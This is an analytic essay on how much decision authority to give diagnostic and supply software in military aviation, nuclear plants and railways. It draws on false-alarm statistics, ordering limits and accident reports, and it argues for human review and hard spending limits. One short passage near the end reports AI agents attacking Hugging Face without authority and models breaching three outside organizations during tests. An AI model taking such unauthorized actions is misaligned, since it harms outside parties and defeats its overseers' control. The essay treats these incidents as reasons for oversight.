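According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the F-35 fighter's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) processes data from the aircraft to identify faults and track the remaining life of critical parts. It also manages maintenance and supplies. ALIS can't release a jet to fly, but a faulty diagnosis can become a work order that maintainers have to spend time investigating and closing.

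Maintainers complained about false alarms early. Representative Michael Turner told a House hearing that he and his colleagues had learned of an 80% false-positive rate during a visit to an air base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*. The Navy's acquisition chief replied that false positives were a "very real concern". Turner's figure was second-hand, and it most naturally means that four in five alarms were false. An alarm that is right one time in five is well worth acting on under the cost rule for a gearbox, but it may not be for a minor electronic fault on a jet that a squadron needs that afternoon.

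The programme responded by putting filters between the diagnostics and the maintainers. A test report quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America's Advanced Stealth Fighter* found no major progress towards the required false-alarm rate. Many false alarms still led to work orders that required no action. New software and hardware tended to create new kinds of false alarm, and the filters lagged behind. Despite its headline, the article describes a problem with fault detection and filtering, so it is weak evidence about how machine learning would perform.

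An alarm filter has decision authority because it can dismiss a real fault before a maintainer sees it. Suppose a squadron's aircraft produce 1,000 alarms, of which 200 are real. A filter that removes 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones leaves 80 false alarms and 190 real ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 20% to about 70%, but the filter has also dismissed ten real faults without giving any maintainer the chance to object. Someone should regularly inspect a sample of the alarms it hides.

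Bad data caused problems beyond the alarms. Air Force Times' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* (2019) reports that two ALIS applications sometimes gave conflicting information about the same aircraft. A maintainer also said the system predicted waits of several years for some parts, so staff had to phone around for a better answer. The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* reports that some crews kept their own databases of parts use on laptops to check ALIS. Duplicate records are wasteful, but they gave the crews evidence independent of the system they were checking, which most reviewers lack.

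F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the jet's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, its latest assessment, for the 2025 fiscal year, says that ALIS can't log these resets automatically and that pilots have tended to underreport them. The F-35's reliability figures therefore overstate how stable its mission systems are. DOT&E wants ODIN, the system replacing ALIS, to record every reset, and it had recommended automatic recording in each of the previous three years. A diagnostic program trained on the existing records would learn from some flights labelled as trouble-free even though a pilot had reset the systems.

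### The Marine Corps and "nearly 90%"

In October 2026 the US Marine Corps chose SteerBridge Strategies, an American company, to develop machine-learning tools that predict which aircraft parts will need replacing. Madata, a Greek news site, reports that earlier development used data from F-35 fighters and KC-130J transport aircraft, and that the Marines plan a trial at one of their facilities in Arizona. The cost, final terms and schedule had not been announced. The tools are meant to support technicians and inspectors, who will still make the decisions.

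In April 2026, Lieutenant General William Swan described nearly 90% accuracy as the benchmark for a useful tool. Nobody has yet shown that the project's new tools meet that target.

The target also needs a definition, because overall accuracy can be high for a program that never warns, as it was with the oil samples. Suppose 20 of 1,000 parts will fail in the next 50 flying hours, and a program warns about 18 of them and 82 healthy parts. It misses 2 failures and gives 82 false warnings, so its accuracy is 91.6%, while a program that predicted no failures would be 98% accurate.

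The program exactly meets the 90% target if that means finding nine in ten failures, but falls far short if it means that nine in ten removed parts turn out to be worn, because only 18 of its 100 warnings are right. The Marines could clarify the target before the Arizona trial by setting separate limits for missed failures and needless removals, and by specifying how far in advance a failure must be predicted.

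### Screening problem reports at nuclear plants

At a US nuclear power plant, anyone who notices a problem, from a leaking pump to a missing label, writes a condition report. Federal quality rules require the plant to identify and correct conditions that could affect safety, and to find the cause of significant ones. A large plant can produce thousands of reports a year. Staff read each one and decide how serious it is, whether it concerns safety equipment and which department should handle it.

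The work suits software that classifies text, because plants have years of old reports with the decisions attached. Idaho National Laboratory has developed such a tool with the industry, and commercial suppliers sell others. Used cautiously, the program suggests a category and a person approves it. Some authority passes to the program if it is instead allowed to handle reports on its own when its confidence is above a set level, leaving the rest to people, because the screening committee may never discuss a report that the program has classed as minor.

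Nuclear plants approve their own screening programs and do not need a licence for each one. They can generally change how they carry out their quality assurance programme without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first, provided they do not reduce their commitments under it. The Commission can inspect the results afterwards. This makes adoption easy, but it also means there is usually no public application through which people can read the evidence or object.

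Agreement with past human decisions is the natural evidence that a screening program works, but it can hide the errors that matter. Suppose a plant writes 6,000 reports a year, of which 60 are significant, and the program handles 4,200 by itself. If it agrees with experienced screeners on 99.5% of those, they would have decided 21 differently. Most of the 21 might be jobs sent to the wrong workshop. But if six are significant problems marked as minor, the program has missed a tenth of the year's significant reports despite its high agreement rate. Repeating human mistakes also raises the program's score, as it does when diagnoses are scored against old repair records.

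Other checks limit the damage. A licensed operator still has to judge whether affected safety equipment can do its job, and the person who wrote the report can complain if nothing happens. The commission's 2023 AI strategy sets out levels of autonomy, from software that offers insights to machines that decide without people, and the commission expects to look more closely at uses with less human involvement. A sensible plant would let the program raise the priority of any report on its own, and have people read a random sample of those it marks as minor.

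### Fewer walks along the track

US railways are a clearer case of software replacing human inspections, because a regulator had to permit it. Federal rules require a qualified inspector to look over the faster main lines twice a week. Automated track inspection uses lasers and other sensors, often on cars in ordinary trains, to measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and any dips or bends. It can measure the track far more often than an inspector can visit, and it detects movements too small to see.

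In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) allowed BNSF, a freight railway, to test the equipment while making fewer visual inspections on part of its network. A 2021 waiver let BNSF continue this on limited routes. The FRA later refused to extend the waiver to more of the network, and in March 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why. The ruling did not establish that the wider programme was safe.

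The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, then asked for a general waiver that would cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. In December 2025 the FRA granted a more limited waiver that, according to press accounts, cut them to once a week. A waiver suspends a rule only for railways that meet its conditions, and the agency can withdraw it.

The railways cited their trials, in which the equipment found many more geometry defects than inspectors had, and the number of defects fell as crews made repairs. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, objected that the machines measure only some of what an inspector looks for. A rotten sleeper or a blocked drain may not change the track's geometry until it has become dangerous.

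Both sides can be right, as a simple model shows. Suppose that every inspection finds any defect it is able to find. With visits twice a week, a new defect waits 1.75 days on average before someone sees it. With weekly visits it waits 3.5 days. If a measuring train passes every day, a geometry defect waits only half a day. Let g be the share of dangerous defects that the equipment can detect. The new arrangement finds defects sooner on average if

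0.5g + 3.5(1 − g) < 1.75

which means that g must be above about 58%. An average can still conceal harm, because every defect that only a person can see now waits twice as long.

The comparison also leaves out the option of running the measuring trains every day and keeping both weekly inspections, which would find more defects than either arrangement. The trials are good evidence for adding the equipment. The main reasons to remove an inspection are to save money and get workers off the track, and removing one needs separate evidence on defects the sensors can't detect. Aviation regulators ask for the same kind of evidence before they grant maintenance credit.

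### The outcomes nobody records

Almost none of the figures from daily use show whether the alerts were correct. The system may record that an engineer rejected an alert, but often nobody records what later happened to the part. A mechanic who accepts an alert removes the part from the aircraft before it can fail, so nobody sees whether it would have failed.

Suppose a program issues 100 alerts. Mechanics act on 60, and a workshop finds wear in 45 of the parts they remove. The mechanics reject the other 40 alerts, and nobody follows those up. The share of all alerts that identified a worn part is then between 45%, if all the rejected alerts were false, and 85%, if all of them were real. A supplier that counts only accepted alerts will report 75%. We can't tell from these figures whether the mechanics were right to reject the 40.

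Lüscher and Martens say in *SWISS and AVIATAR Cooperation*, a presentation by the airline SWISS and Lufthansa Technik, that useful prediction depends on knowing why parts were removed, and on test results and workshop reports, as well as on data from the aircraft. Boeing likewise describes removing parts early to take them apart and check its diagnoses.

Even a perfect workshop inspection can't show when a worn part would have failed. Army officials told GAO that sensors on an Apache helicopter had found a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and that the warning may have saved two lives. The Army was right to remove the gearbox, but nobody can safely fly with it again to find out how long it would have lasted, so the number of lives saved remains an estimate.

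Operators could test how accurate alerts are for cheap parts whose failure causes only a delay. An airline could replace a random half of the valves that trigger an alert, leave the rest in service under normal checks, and count how many of those fail in the next month. It could not do that with a gearbox. For gearboxes, the best it can do is record every rejected alert with the reason, the data on the screen and the findings at the next inspection, and send enough removed parts to a workshop to learn how badly worn they were.

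## Trials and field use in military supply

Most supply decisions have lower stakes than a decision to fly an aircraft, and a clerk can reverse many of them, such as a routine order for too many fuel filters. But small errors can build up for months before anyone notices, and some mistakes cannot be corrected in time, as when a battalion runs out of ammunition days before the next delivery.

Enemies also have good reason to attack supply data. Aguirre (2026), in *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics*, lists malware in supply databases, false GPS signals that misdirect convoys, and jamming of the links between supply units. An enemy who can only read the data still benefits, because a sudden rise in fuel orders may reveal a coming attack.

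### Ordering filters automatically

Suppose that a brigade's trucks use 20 fuel filters a day on average, and that a delivery arrives nine days after the order. The program must order while the shelf still holds enough filters for those nine days, plus a safety stock in case use is unusually high. The level at which it orders is the reorder point:

reorder point = daily use × lead time + safety stock

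If daily use has a standard deviation of 8 filters, and one day's use doesn't affect the next day's, the standard deviation over nine days is 8 × √9 = 24. To keep the chance of running out before the delivery at 5%, the brigade needs a safety stock of 1.645 × 24, or about 40 filters. The reorder point is 20 × 9 + 40 = 220. Whenever stock falls to 220, the program orders 300 more, enough for 15 days.

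Uncertain deliveries can require much more safety stock than uneven use does. If fighting along the roads makes the lead time vary with a standard deviation of three days, the safety stock becomes

1.645 × √(9 × 8² + 20² × 3²) ≈ 106

A program trained on records from peacetime, when deliveries were punctual, would set it far too low. The lead time stays at nine days in the rest of the example.

At $40 a filter, a normal order costs $12,000. The brigade could let the program place such orders alone, and require a person's approval for anything beyond these limits:

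| Limit | What the program may do alone | An error the limit would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Order up to 600 filters in any 20 days | The program overlooks an order already on its way and repeats it every day |
| Value | Spend up to $15,000 per order | The catalogue changes to boxes of ten, and the program orders 300 boxes for $120,000 |
| Priority | Use routine priority only | A false reading moves the filters ahead of other units' urgent parts |

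The brigade needs both the quantity limit and the value limit. An order for 300 boxes would pass the quantity check if the program counted each box as one filter. If the program did not count filters in transit, it would place nine orders before the first one arrived. Each order would be within the value limit, but together they would total 2,700 filters, enough for 135 days. The quantity limit would send the third of these orders to a person.

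### When the data are wrong or the link fails

If mechanics take one filter a day without recording it, none of these limits catches the error. Each day the record overstates the stock by one more filter, and within about a month most of the safety stock is gone. After about seven months, the shelf is empty while the record still shows more than 220 filters. Nobody can take any more, so the recorded number stops falling and the program never orders again. A monthly shelf count would keep the error to about 30 filters.

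A sudden increase in use can cause a shortage sooner. If a delivery has just raised stock to 340 filters when the brigade starts to advance and its trucks begin to use 40 a day, the stock will last eight and a half days. The length of any shortage then depends on when the next delivery arrives.

| What the program has to work with | Next order | Delivery | Days without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
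| Correct stock counts, but the old forecast of 20 a day | Day 3 | Day 12 | 3.5 |
| No link to the brigade, and it assumes 20 a day | Day 6 | Day 15 | 6.5 |
| No link to the brigade, and it assumes 40 a day | Day 0 | Day 9 | 0.5 |
| Notice of the advance from planners, one day ahead | The day before | Day 8 | 0 |

The simplest remedy is for planners to enter the advance in the program, because they know about it before it shows up in any stock count. The next best is to have the program assume heavy use when the data stop. The US Army already does something similar with helicopter parts. Engineers assume hard flying for any hours the monitor failed to record.

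If the brigade loses its link but stays where it is, that rule leaves it with 15 days' worth of extra filters, which does little harm. Applied to fuel, the same rule could send out a needless convoy. If jamming cuts off ten brigades at once, ten programs will place extra orders on the same day, so the depot also needs a limit on the combined orders.

An enemy with access to the database could also make the program order too late. If the enemy changes the recorded use from 20 filters a day to 10, the reorder point falls to 130. The brigade then runs out two and a half days before each delivery, although every order is within the limits. The limits only prevent excessive orders, so a person should also have to approve any large cut in the reorder point.

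### Planning tools since the Gulf War

Military planners have used AI to help with supply since at least 1990, when US forces were moving to Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Hedberg (2002) credits Ted Kral, a programme manager at the contractor BBN Technologies, with the idea for the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped people plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe. DART could check whether enough transport was available for a plan, but it did not order any movements.

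Victor Reis, then director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said that within a few months DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI. Reis had an interest in showing that the spending was worthwhile, and a broader version of the claim, covering all US government research on AI, has also circulated. The cost of the airlift does make large savings plausible. According to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, a typical mission to the Gulf cost $280,000, and more than 25,000 had been flown by August 1991. That comes to about $7 billion, so a planning program that made the airlift 1% cheaper would have saved about $70 million. Nobody could measure the actual savings by repeating the same airlift without the software.

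The airlift had its own scheduling program, which the Military Airlift Command developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Pentagon was still working on flight scheduling in February 2025, when the Defense Innovation Unit's *Air Logistics Optimization Prototyped for DoD Leveraging Enterprise Commercial Solutions* (2025) announced prototypes from Amazon, C3 AI and Google to optimise and automate it.

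### Project Convergence

Project Convergence is a series of US Army experiments with new technology. The Army tried out predictive logistics in the 2022 round, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence 22*. In the scenario for Capstone 5, in March 2025, the five armed services had to retake the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California, from an enemy, as Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* (2025) describes.

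Soldiers at Capstone 5 used Next Generation Command and Control, the prototype on which Olsen bases his example of a fuel forecast. He says early experiments show that such tools can speed up decisions and improve supply planning, but only when units' data are timely and reliable. He gives no figures, and the success he describes in most detail came from artillery software in a later exercise.

Govini's *Logistics*, a page advertising the company's software, links the product to Capstone 5 and claims that teams now plan a resupply in one hour instead of 36 and resolve a risk in 15 minutes instead of four hours. The software predicts shortages and produces load plans and convoy routes. Govini doesn't say who measured these times, how many plans they cover or whether the faster plans were as good. Without that last comparison, the figures don't show that resupply improved, because a faster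 plan could leave a company without fuel that the slower one would have delivered.

In another part of the experiment, uncrewed vessels carried supplies from ship to shore in Hawaii. Software controlled the journey, while people still chose what to send. A concept developer quoted in the U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics* was impressed that one soldier could control many vessels. Using uncrewed vessels keeps sailors out of danger, but a soldier overseeing ten of them can watch each for an average of only six minutes an hour.

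A second lieutenant at the Army's logistics school has published a test with actual counts, though on invented data. Thierfeldt (2026), in *Sustainment Proactivity*, built a model that estimates a truck's chance of breaking down on a convoy from its age, its last service, its load, the temperature and the terrain. He tried it on 120 simulated trips, 15 of which ended in a breakdown. When he set it to issue an alert at an estimated 25% chance of failure, it gave 22 alerts, 7 of them correct, and missed the other 8 breakdowns. (The article puts the share of correct alerts at 22%, but 7 out of 22 is 32%.)

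Even this weak model could help a commander choose trucks. Trucks with an alert broke down on 32% of trips, compared with 8% for trucks without one. In a convoy of 40 trucks chosen at random, about five would break down, compared with about three if none had an alert. But Thierfeldt built the links between these conditions and breakdowns into his data, so the test mainly shows that the model can find them. Accuracy is again misleading, because with the threshold at 50% the model never gave an alert and was still right on 87.5% of trips.

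### The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool

A larger trial is under way across several commands. In August 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for software to plan the supply of munitions, fuel, medical materials and spare parts. Jamison (2025) reports in *DOD Seeks Proposals for Advanced Joint Sustainment Decision Tool* that the unit wanted "agentic workflows", in which programs work through a series of steps by themselves, and algorithms that experts could verify mathematically.

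Mathematical verification is useful but limited. It can prove that a program found the fastest set of routes for the data it received, but not that the fuel reports were accurate or that the fastest routes were the safest.

In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) awarded contracts to Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs to prototype an AI decision support tool for logistics. Jamison (2026), in *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*, says the tool should anticipate needs and manage distribution weeks ahead. The Pentagon did not disclose the contracts' value, according to Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools*. Logistics staff in the Pacific, Europe and North America and staff at the Defense Logistics Agency are giving feedback on the prototypes. The first contract period runs until March 2027.

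*ASI Awarded Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Prototype OTA* (2026), an Air Space Intelligence announcement published by Soldier Systems, describes software that offers commanders several plans and shows how each would strain the supply network. The software makes forecasts and recommendations, and people place the orders.

So far the benefits are only asserted. In Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain*, part of a series sponsored by a technology company, Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command says the AI can assess the loss of a port or railway and recommend alternatives in seconds. He estimates a group working with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks.

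Toomey also thinks the tool reduces bias, because officers who have worked hard on a plan want it to win. That is a reasonable argument for having software criticise a plan that people wrote. It's much weaker if the same software also wrote the plan, since a wrong assumption about fuel use could affect both the plan and the criticism. The officers would have to find the error themselves, and the experiments on automation bias suggest they often wouldn't.

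The testers could still get good evidence before the trial ends by using the tool to predict shortages from the early data of a finished exercise, then comparing the predictions with the shortages that occurred. If planners also made predictions by hand from the same data, the testers would learn whether the tool was more accurate or only faster.

### Parts for an old training jet

The Defense Logistics Agency buys, stores and ships supplies for the American armed forces. *DLA leadership emphasizes AI, partnerships as critical to warfighter readiness* (Mahoney, 2026), written by a member of the agency's public affairs office, reports that the agency's director, Lieutenant General Mark Simerly, called AI "the new gunpowder" in February 2026. The agency's leaders described using AI to predict needs and said that employees had developed some of the tools. One general said that a better view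 of stocks had helped the agency respond quickly to problems such as uniform shortages. None of them gave a measured result for the AI.

The agency's J85 contract is easier to assess because it covers one engine. The J85 powers the T-38, the US Air Force's pilot-training jet. Several organisations manage the engine's roughly 6,000 separate parts, and one missing part can keep an engine on the ground. If a repair needs 50 different parts, each in stock 98% of the time, and shortages are independent, all 50 are available for only 36% of repairs (0.98⁵⁰). Raising each part's availability to 99.5% would increase that to 78%.

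GE Aerospace, which makes the engine, and the software company Palantir began a pilot project in early 2024. In *How AI is increasing readiness in aerospace and defense industry*, an interview that GE Aerospace sponsored, an executive says the software can warn that a part will run short in four weeks and use a language model to recommend a solution. GE Aerospace (2026) announced in February that the agency had awarded it a seven-month contract for this work, with an option for another four years and five months. The software predicts when the Air Force will need parts and identifies supply problems, and its users make the decisions.

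In March, GE Aerospace (2026) described a broader use of Palantir's software in its own supply chain, including sourcing, allocation and fulfilment, where AI agents help automate repetitive work. This comes closer to software that places orders, but the company doesn't specify whether an agent can commit money or assign a scarce part without a person's approval. Repetitive work includes both checking delivery dates and sending purchase orders, and a mistake in a purchase order costs much more.

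GE Aerospace says the pilot improved readiness and efficiency but publishes no numbers. In July, the head of the Air Force's engine office sounded more cautious, calling supply-chain management a "new and upcoming area" for his office (McDonald, 2026, *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts*). The Air Force should check the forecasts itself, because a company that sells engine parts could profit from a program that recommends too many.

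The Air Force could measure the results by counting the days that engines spend waiting for parts before and after the software arrived, and comparing the change with that for an older engine that doesn't use it. It should also count false warnings. If the software checks 6,000 parts a week and wrongly predicts a shortage for 1% of them, supply staff will have to deal with 60 false warnings a week.

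### Who should start a delivery

Army doctrine already favours anticipating shortages, but writers on military supply disagree about how far to go. Solis (2026), in *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage*, wants supplies to arrive before a unit asks for them. He argues that a unit is already at risk by the time it asks, because it may be running short and its radio message may reveal its intentions. In his hypothetical scenario, the Army has solved this problem by 2035, with programs that forecast vehicle faults one to three days ahead. His evidence comes from retailers that move goods closer to customers before those customers order.

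Sending unneeded supplies is a more serious mistake for an army than for a retailer, because it risks the lives of a convoy's crew and not only money. Suppose that 20 of every 100 convoys sent on a forecast turn out to be unnecessary, and the other 80 each spare a unit from having to request supplies. Forecasting is then safer only if requesting supplies and waiting for them is more than a quarter as dangerous as running a convoy.

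Solis proposes to deal with jamming by running the forecasts on computers that travel with the unit. That would help the unit plan, but a depot 100 kilometres away wouldn't receive the forecasts. Either the depot would have to send supplies based on old data, or the unit would have to break radio silence, which is the risk Solis wants to avoid.

In *The Army doesn't need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture*, Waller (2026), another writer at the University of Arkansas, thinks the Army should first settle who may start a delivery. He imagines a brigade spread over 200 kilometres in which two battalions send emergency fuel requests without knowing about each other's. Higher headquarters has only partial information and rushes fuel forward, which uses up scarce transport and makes the convoys easier to detect.

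Units also tend to ask for more than they need when they expect shortages. If a company, its battalion and its brigade each add 20% to the request, the final request is 73% larger than the real need. A program that forwards these requests instantly only makes the depot run out sooner.

Waller's remedy is borrowed from retail, where some suppliers monitor a shop's stock and decide when to refill it. A central cell would track consumption across the brigade and send supplies under rules agreed in advance, with separate rules for units that lose contact. He proposes trying this with one group of important repair parts or medical supplies and counting emergency deliveries and shortages. It would be a good experiment, but it's still a proposal, and the commercial improvements he cites came from companies whose suppliers weren't under attack. He also wants steadier deliveries to give the enemy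 fewer targets, although a very regular schedule could make each convoy easier to predict.

In *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, Army officers Shackelford and Lilly (2026) worry more about commanders who follow the software. They want leaders to treat an optimised plan as a starting point they are free to depart from. They add that the data often begin with a supply specialist typing in a truck's mileage and hours, so leaders need to know how those entries are made and where they go wrong. This is a higher standard than Toomey's wish for a tool that people can work out by clicking around for a few minutes, because an officer could learn the screen that quickly but not the weaknesses of the data.

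Their advice suits fuel and ammunition, where a commander may know about an attack that isn't in the program's data. It makes less sense for routine filter orders, which cost too little to justify a review. Waller has the better case on what should come first. Clear limits on the program's authority would have caught the box error and the repeated orders in the filter example, while a better forecasting model would not have.

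### Trusting agents to act

The Air Force is considering similar questions about agents in combat. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reported in September that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reported that an executive from Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons, said at a conference the same month that people should start in the loop and eventually move outside it. His main reason was speed, since crews may have only seconds to stop a drone attack, but a supply officer with nine days before a delivery has much less reason to give up approval.

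Someone who supervises an agent also has to judge its surprising decisions. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot of uncrewed combat aircraft argues that an agent's behaviour can be both unexpected and correct, and that operators need a manual for judging it. In military supply, an unusual order for filters might be a mistake or a sensible response to forecast dust storms. A supply officer can tell which only if the agent attaches the data behind the order and the officer has time to read it.

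War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* recommends putting agents under commanders who are accountable for the risk, and qualifying them on real missions. Its author runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby to buy underpriced computer hardware. The article also gives a good reason to authorise agents one task at a time. One recent model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a task that takes a person ten seconds. So an agent that plans convoys well may still misread a unit of measure in a parts catalogue.

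Commands also need to know which agents they have. Air Force Materiel Command, which equips and supports the service, plans to spend about six months listing its data and uses of AI before moving to later steps, according to Executive Gov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*.

In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had likely attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authority. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's July article *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

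The brigade should therefore enforce its limits in the purchasing system, which can reject an order even when the agent fails to follow its instructions. The system should also track the total value of an agent's orders over time. Otherwise, an agent that mistook boxes for single filters could buy 300 boxes in ten orders of 30, at $12,000 per order, and each order would pass both the quantity and value checks.

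## Accident reports in which a warning was missed, overridden or absent

Accident investigators can establish what the screen showed, who looked at it, what they thought it meant and what was wrong with the part. Airlines seldom record details like these about an ordinary alert. The main cases below concern three helicopters and a tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so that it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane.

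These aircraft used vibration sensors, metal-chip detectors and alert thresholds for monitoring, not modern AI, so the cases are not evidence of how accurate machine learning is.

### A warning at the edge of a chart

On the evening of 27 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A (G-WNSR) returned to Aberdeen after a day of flights to North Sea platforms. A bearing in its tail rotor had begun to fail. The bearing connects the spinning tail rotor to the non-rotating part that the pilot's pedals move. If it fails, the pilot can't control which way the helicopter points.

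The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) had detected the problem. Software measured the vibration energy between 15 and 20 kHz and divided it by the helicopter's own average, so a healthy bearing gave a ratio of about 1. The alert threshold was 1.75. The ratio first exceeded it 6.9 hours into the day's operations and later reached just over 17.

The *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), explains how two engineers missed these readings. The engineer responsible for the helicopter, whom the report calls Engineer A, loaded the data that evening, and the main program showed everything in green. A separate tool charted the bearing readings but didn't flag those above the threshold, so the engineer had to spot them.

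The chart made that hard. Its vertical axis stretched automatically to fit the reading of 17, which pushed the red threshold line down from its usual place near the top. Its horizontal axis covered 82 days, so the two largest readings, both from the last hour, occupied less than 0.05% of the chart's width, at the right-hand edge.

Engineer A noticed that the red line was in an odd place and suspected a high reading. He asked a colleague, Engineer B, and they tried several times to zoom in. In the main program, a user could zoom in by dragging a box down and to the right or up and to the right. In the separate tool, only dragging down and to the right worked, and every other direction zoomed out. The user guide described the method that worked in both, but not the difference between them.

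When the zoom failed, both engineers concluded that the software probably had a glitch. Each engineer's agreement strengthened the other's belief, which the AAIB calls mutual reinforcement. But both were relying on the same failed zoom, so they were counting the same evidence twice, an error researchers call correlation neglect.

Engineer A was still uneasy, and made a mental note to tell his supervisor before he released the helicopter. He then spent the evening on other maintenance, completed the paperwork at about 11:45 pm and forgot. The AAIB describes this as a failure of prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. He had been absorbed in checking safety-critical work. He had also left work for an hour that evening to meet the police about an attempted break-in at his garage, and the prospect of going home may have brought the break-in back to mind. No work remained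 to hand over to the night shift, so he had no conversation about the helicopter that might have reminded him.

The next morning, the system took 12 sets of readings from the tail gearbox on the first leg, and the last nine exceeded the threshold. Nobody on board could see the readings. When the pilots lifted off from the Elgin platform, the helicopter swung 45 degrees to the right. They landed, tried again, found the controls responded normally and blamed the wind.

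Five minutes later, about four feet above the deck of another platform, the pilots lost all directional control. The helicopter landed hard and turned through 187 degrees before it stopped near the edge. All 11 people on board were unhurt. The AAIB says that if the failure had come earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have come down in the sea out of control. The operator's specialists in Norway, who reviewed the data each morning, also found the high readings, but they phoned Aberdeen more than four hours after the accident.

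### Access, authority and a second signature

Engineer A had the authority to ground the helicopter, and the AAIB says that staff would have replaced the bearing if they had recognised the warning. He lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because the display hid the size of the problem, so more power to override the system would not have helped.

A form of one-way authority might have helped. If the software had blocked the release until someone had investigated the high readings, the helicopter would have stayed on the ground even if the engineers misunderstood the chart and Engineer A forgot his mental note.

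The operator instead required a second licensed engineer to do another check before each release. That may catch a forgotten step, but two licensed engineers had already looked at this chart. A second check is much more useful if the second person examines the data separately, before hearing the first person's opinion.

In May 2015, 19 months before the accident, the manufacturer had made available new software whose opening page listed every reading above a threshold. The operator was trying it out, but engineers were still using the older tool for their daily decisions when the accident happened, because the manufacturer didn't issue the matching changes to the maintenance manual until March 2017. Caution about changing approved procedures usually protects safety, but here it also delayed the use of a safer display.

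### Four hours to find a fault

Even a perfect reading of the chart would have helped only if someone had downloaded the data in time. The bearing gave about four flying hours of warning. The operator allowed up to five flying hours between downloads, which is well below the CAA's limit of 25 but still longer than the warning.

If a fault can start at any time between downloads, and staff read each download correctly at once, the chance of catching it is

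warning time / time between downloads

up to a maximum of 100%. The table compares the actual warning with one of 16 hours.

| Flying hours between downloads | Chance of catching a fault with 4 hours of warning | Chance with 16 hours of warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 100% |
| 25 | 16% | 64% |

Better analysis could give a longer warning than greater sensitivity would. After the accident, the manufacturer developed new indicators that gave just over 16 flying hours of notice when run on the recorded data from G-WNSR. Changing the threshold on the old indicator gave no extra time. However, the engineers already knew about this failure when they designed the new indicators, and another bearing might fail faster.

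The monitor also sampled the tail-rotor sensor for only ten seconds at a time before processing the data and moving on to other sensors. A full cycle in cruise took about eight minutes, so each sensor's data covered about 2% of the cruise.

The AAIB recommended that regulators require near real-time analysis, with any high reading available to the crew at least before take-off and after landing. On G-WNSR, this would have given the pilots at least two chances to stop before a departure. It would also avoid much of the danger that made the CAA oppose cockpit alerts, because a crew on a platform can respond to a false alarm by staying there.

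In 2015 the manufacturer raised this system's alert threshold from 1.75 to 2.5 for users of the new software because a production problem, since resolved, had caused many false alerts. It lowered the threshold again in January 2017. The change did not contribute to the accident because the operator's older software still used 1.75.

The fleet-wide inspection that followed is unusual because the manufacturer examined the removed parts. By April 2017, operators had reported on 253 helicopters and removed 19 of the shafts that contain the bearing, ten because the vibration ratio was above 1.75 and nine because of what mechanics saw or felt. The manufacturer found unusual wear in only one of the 19, so at least nine of the ten vibration alerts led to the removal of a bearing without unusual wear. That is unsurprising when faults are rare, and it is not a good reason to ignore the next alert,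 because replacing nine good bearings is far better than losing a helicopter with 11 people in it.

### The Osprey that flew on

On 29 November 2023 a CV-22B Osprey, the US Air Force's special-operations tiltrotor, crashed into the sea off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. The crew had received repeated warnings about the gearbox that drives the left rotor.

Detectors in that gearbox catch magnetic metal particles in the oil. An electric current is then applied to burn each one off. If this works, the crew see a "chip burn" message in white text, with no sound. If three attempts fail, they see a yellow "chips" caution and hear a tone. The sequence in the table comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, with times rounded to the minute.

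| Minutes after first message | Message | What the flight manual called for | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First chip burn | No landing | Acknowledged it |
| Less than 1 | Second chip burn | No landing | Went on coordinating the exercise for about three minutes, then discussed the messages |
| 12 | Third chip burn | "Land as soon as practical" | Watched for other symptoms and told the second Osprey that they would continue |
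| 17 | Fourth chip burn | No change | Worked on a faulty intelligence receiver |
| 27 | Fifth chip burn | No change | Continued the flight |
| 30 | Chips that would not burn off | "Land as soon as possible" | Turned towards the airport on Yakushima |
| 49 | Gearbox failure | – | Lost control half a mile from the runway |

The pilot did not break a rule by continuing after the third chip burn. The instruction to land "as soon as practical" advised against a long flight but let him choose the landing site and the length of the flight. The guidance also listed things to consider before deciding whether to continue the mission, including local repair facilities and the other systems still working.

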